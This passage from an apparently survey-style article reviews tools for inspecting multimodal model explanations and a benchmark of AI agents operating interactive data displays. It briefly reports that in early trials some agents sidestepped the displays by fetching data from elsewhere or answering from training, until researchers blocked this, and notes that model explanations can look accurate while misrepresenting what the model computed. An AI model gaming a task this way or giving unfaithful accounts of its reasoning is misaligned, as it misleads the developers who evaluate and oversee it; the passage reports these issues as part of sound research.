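This is a fairer comparison than most in the field, because the competing system had the same information and every participant tried both. The gain is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the extra flagged cases runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The differences in cases opened and in ratings of efficiency, trust and score transparency were not statistically significant.

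The researchers also counted every problem a participant raised and did not check whether it was real. They had the images and the correct answers, so an independent judge could have checked all the flagged cases in a few hours. Hossain and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with practice, which a longer study could test.

Participants used the working behind the scores to criticise them. Some found that the software had chosen irrelevant concepts or asked uninformative questions. Several noticed that hiding the answer words sometimes left nothing to judge. When a model wrongly called a black shirt white, Contrastiveness was 0.001, partly because the colour words were missing.

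### An accurate explanation may not be the real one

ExCritique checks an explanation against the image, the question and the possible answers. Hossain and colleagues point out that this doesn't test faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects what the model computed. They had the model answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

An explanation can have either property without the other. If a model misreads the shadows in a photograph and cites them, it may be reporting the real cause of its error, but its explanation would score badly on Visual Fidelity. Another model might answer correctly from general knowledge, then describe details of the image that had no effect on its answer. That explanation could score perfectly on all three measures and still mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the model uses images.

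Attribution displays are based on the model's calculation, though they can distort it. A written explanation is another output of the model, so displaying it is more useful for deciding whether to accept an answer than for finding a fault in the model.

A developer can still test an explanation without access to the parameters. If a model cites the clock, the developer can cover the clock or change its time and ask again. If the answer changes to match the clock, that is good evidence that the model uses it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the shadows might have been enough for the model to answer the same way. ExCritique doesn't let developers edit the image like this, although LVLM-Interpret's image editor shows that the function would fit easily into such an interface.

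### When software operates the display

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software, can now operate visual analytics systems themselves. *VACP* (Stähle, Gyarmati et al., 2026) tested agents on five interactive displays of data on subjects such as flights, weather and cars. Each display had three tasks, which involved locating, identifying or comparing something in the data. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded.

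Agents that worked from screenshots and the web page's code completed between 28% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model. They had trouble reading exact values and selecting precisely with the mouse. The researchers then added the Visual Analytics Context Protocol, which describes the display's current state, lists the available actions, and lets an agent carry them out and query the data behind a chart. Agents that had only the protocol, with no screenshots, completed 97% of the tasks. Newer models may need less help, but an exact description of the data will probably remain cheaper and more reliable than a picture of it.

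Much of the gain came from the data queries, since agents did worse when the researchers removed them, especially on tasks that needed exact values. An agent that can query a table doesn't need to read the chart, so the results don't show that agents understand visual displays. In early trials, some agents avoided the displays by downloading the data from elsewhere or answering from what they had learned in training, and the researchers had to block this.

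Seven people, six of them experts in visual analytics or human-computer interaction, completed 86% of the tasks. The researchers reworded some ambiguous tasks afterwards, so this result can't be fairly compared with the agents' results. The tasks were elementary, and one participant said that real analysis is more complex and open-ended. Stähle and colleagues don't claim that the protocol supports that kind of work yet.

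An agent could probably answer most of the M2Lens designers' seven questions, such as which modality dominates and which clips have the largest errors, because the software already stores the answers. The expert would still have to judge whether the important features are plausible. The researcher who suspected EF-LSTM of misusing pitch had listened to the clips. An agent that only queried the attributions would have correctly reported that high pitch lowered the score, but might not have noticed anything odd about it.

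If an agent does the searching, experts mostly see the cases it selected, so they are less likely to come across something that neither they nor the agent was looking for. The agent's report is also fluent text that needs checking. The protocol can help because designers can use it to record each step and let users return to earlier states. An expert could use the record to see which clips the agent never opened.

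The protocol also lets designers record what a display doesn't show, such as the reason for a design decision. In M2Lens, an agent could use such a note to warn users about the labelling rule behind "complement", which a guide limited to the chart can't do.

### Which design principles still hold

Starting with an overview is as useful as before, and ExCritique's interviewees asked for one unprompted. The overview now has to summarise scores or groups of words, because nobody can look through 25,000 attention maps. VL-InterpreT's grid gives an overview of a model's heads, but it doesn't help users find the cases where the model fails.

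Linked views and filters also work for large multimodal models with little change. Units that people can name, such as Cascone and colleagues' sources and sounds, work too, although software increasingly has to identify them in free text. Giving each class its own colour works only when the model chooses from a short list. ExCritique instead colours its map by the score the user selects.

Sorting to find the worst cases is less reliable when another model does the scoring than it was in M2Lens, which could compare each prediction with a human score. A wrong explanation can rank among the best, as the one about green particles did for Contrastiveness. Several ExCritique users looked instead for cases where the scores disagreed. One found cases with high Contrastiveness and low Concept Attribution in two clicks.

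Access to the original recording or image matters more than it did in 2021, because a model's written explanation can convince people by itself, which a sentiment score of +2 rarely does. If the explanation cites clocks and shadows in a photograph, the quickest way to check whether the shadows are there is to look at the photograph.
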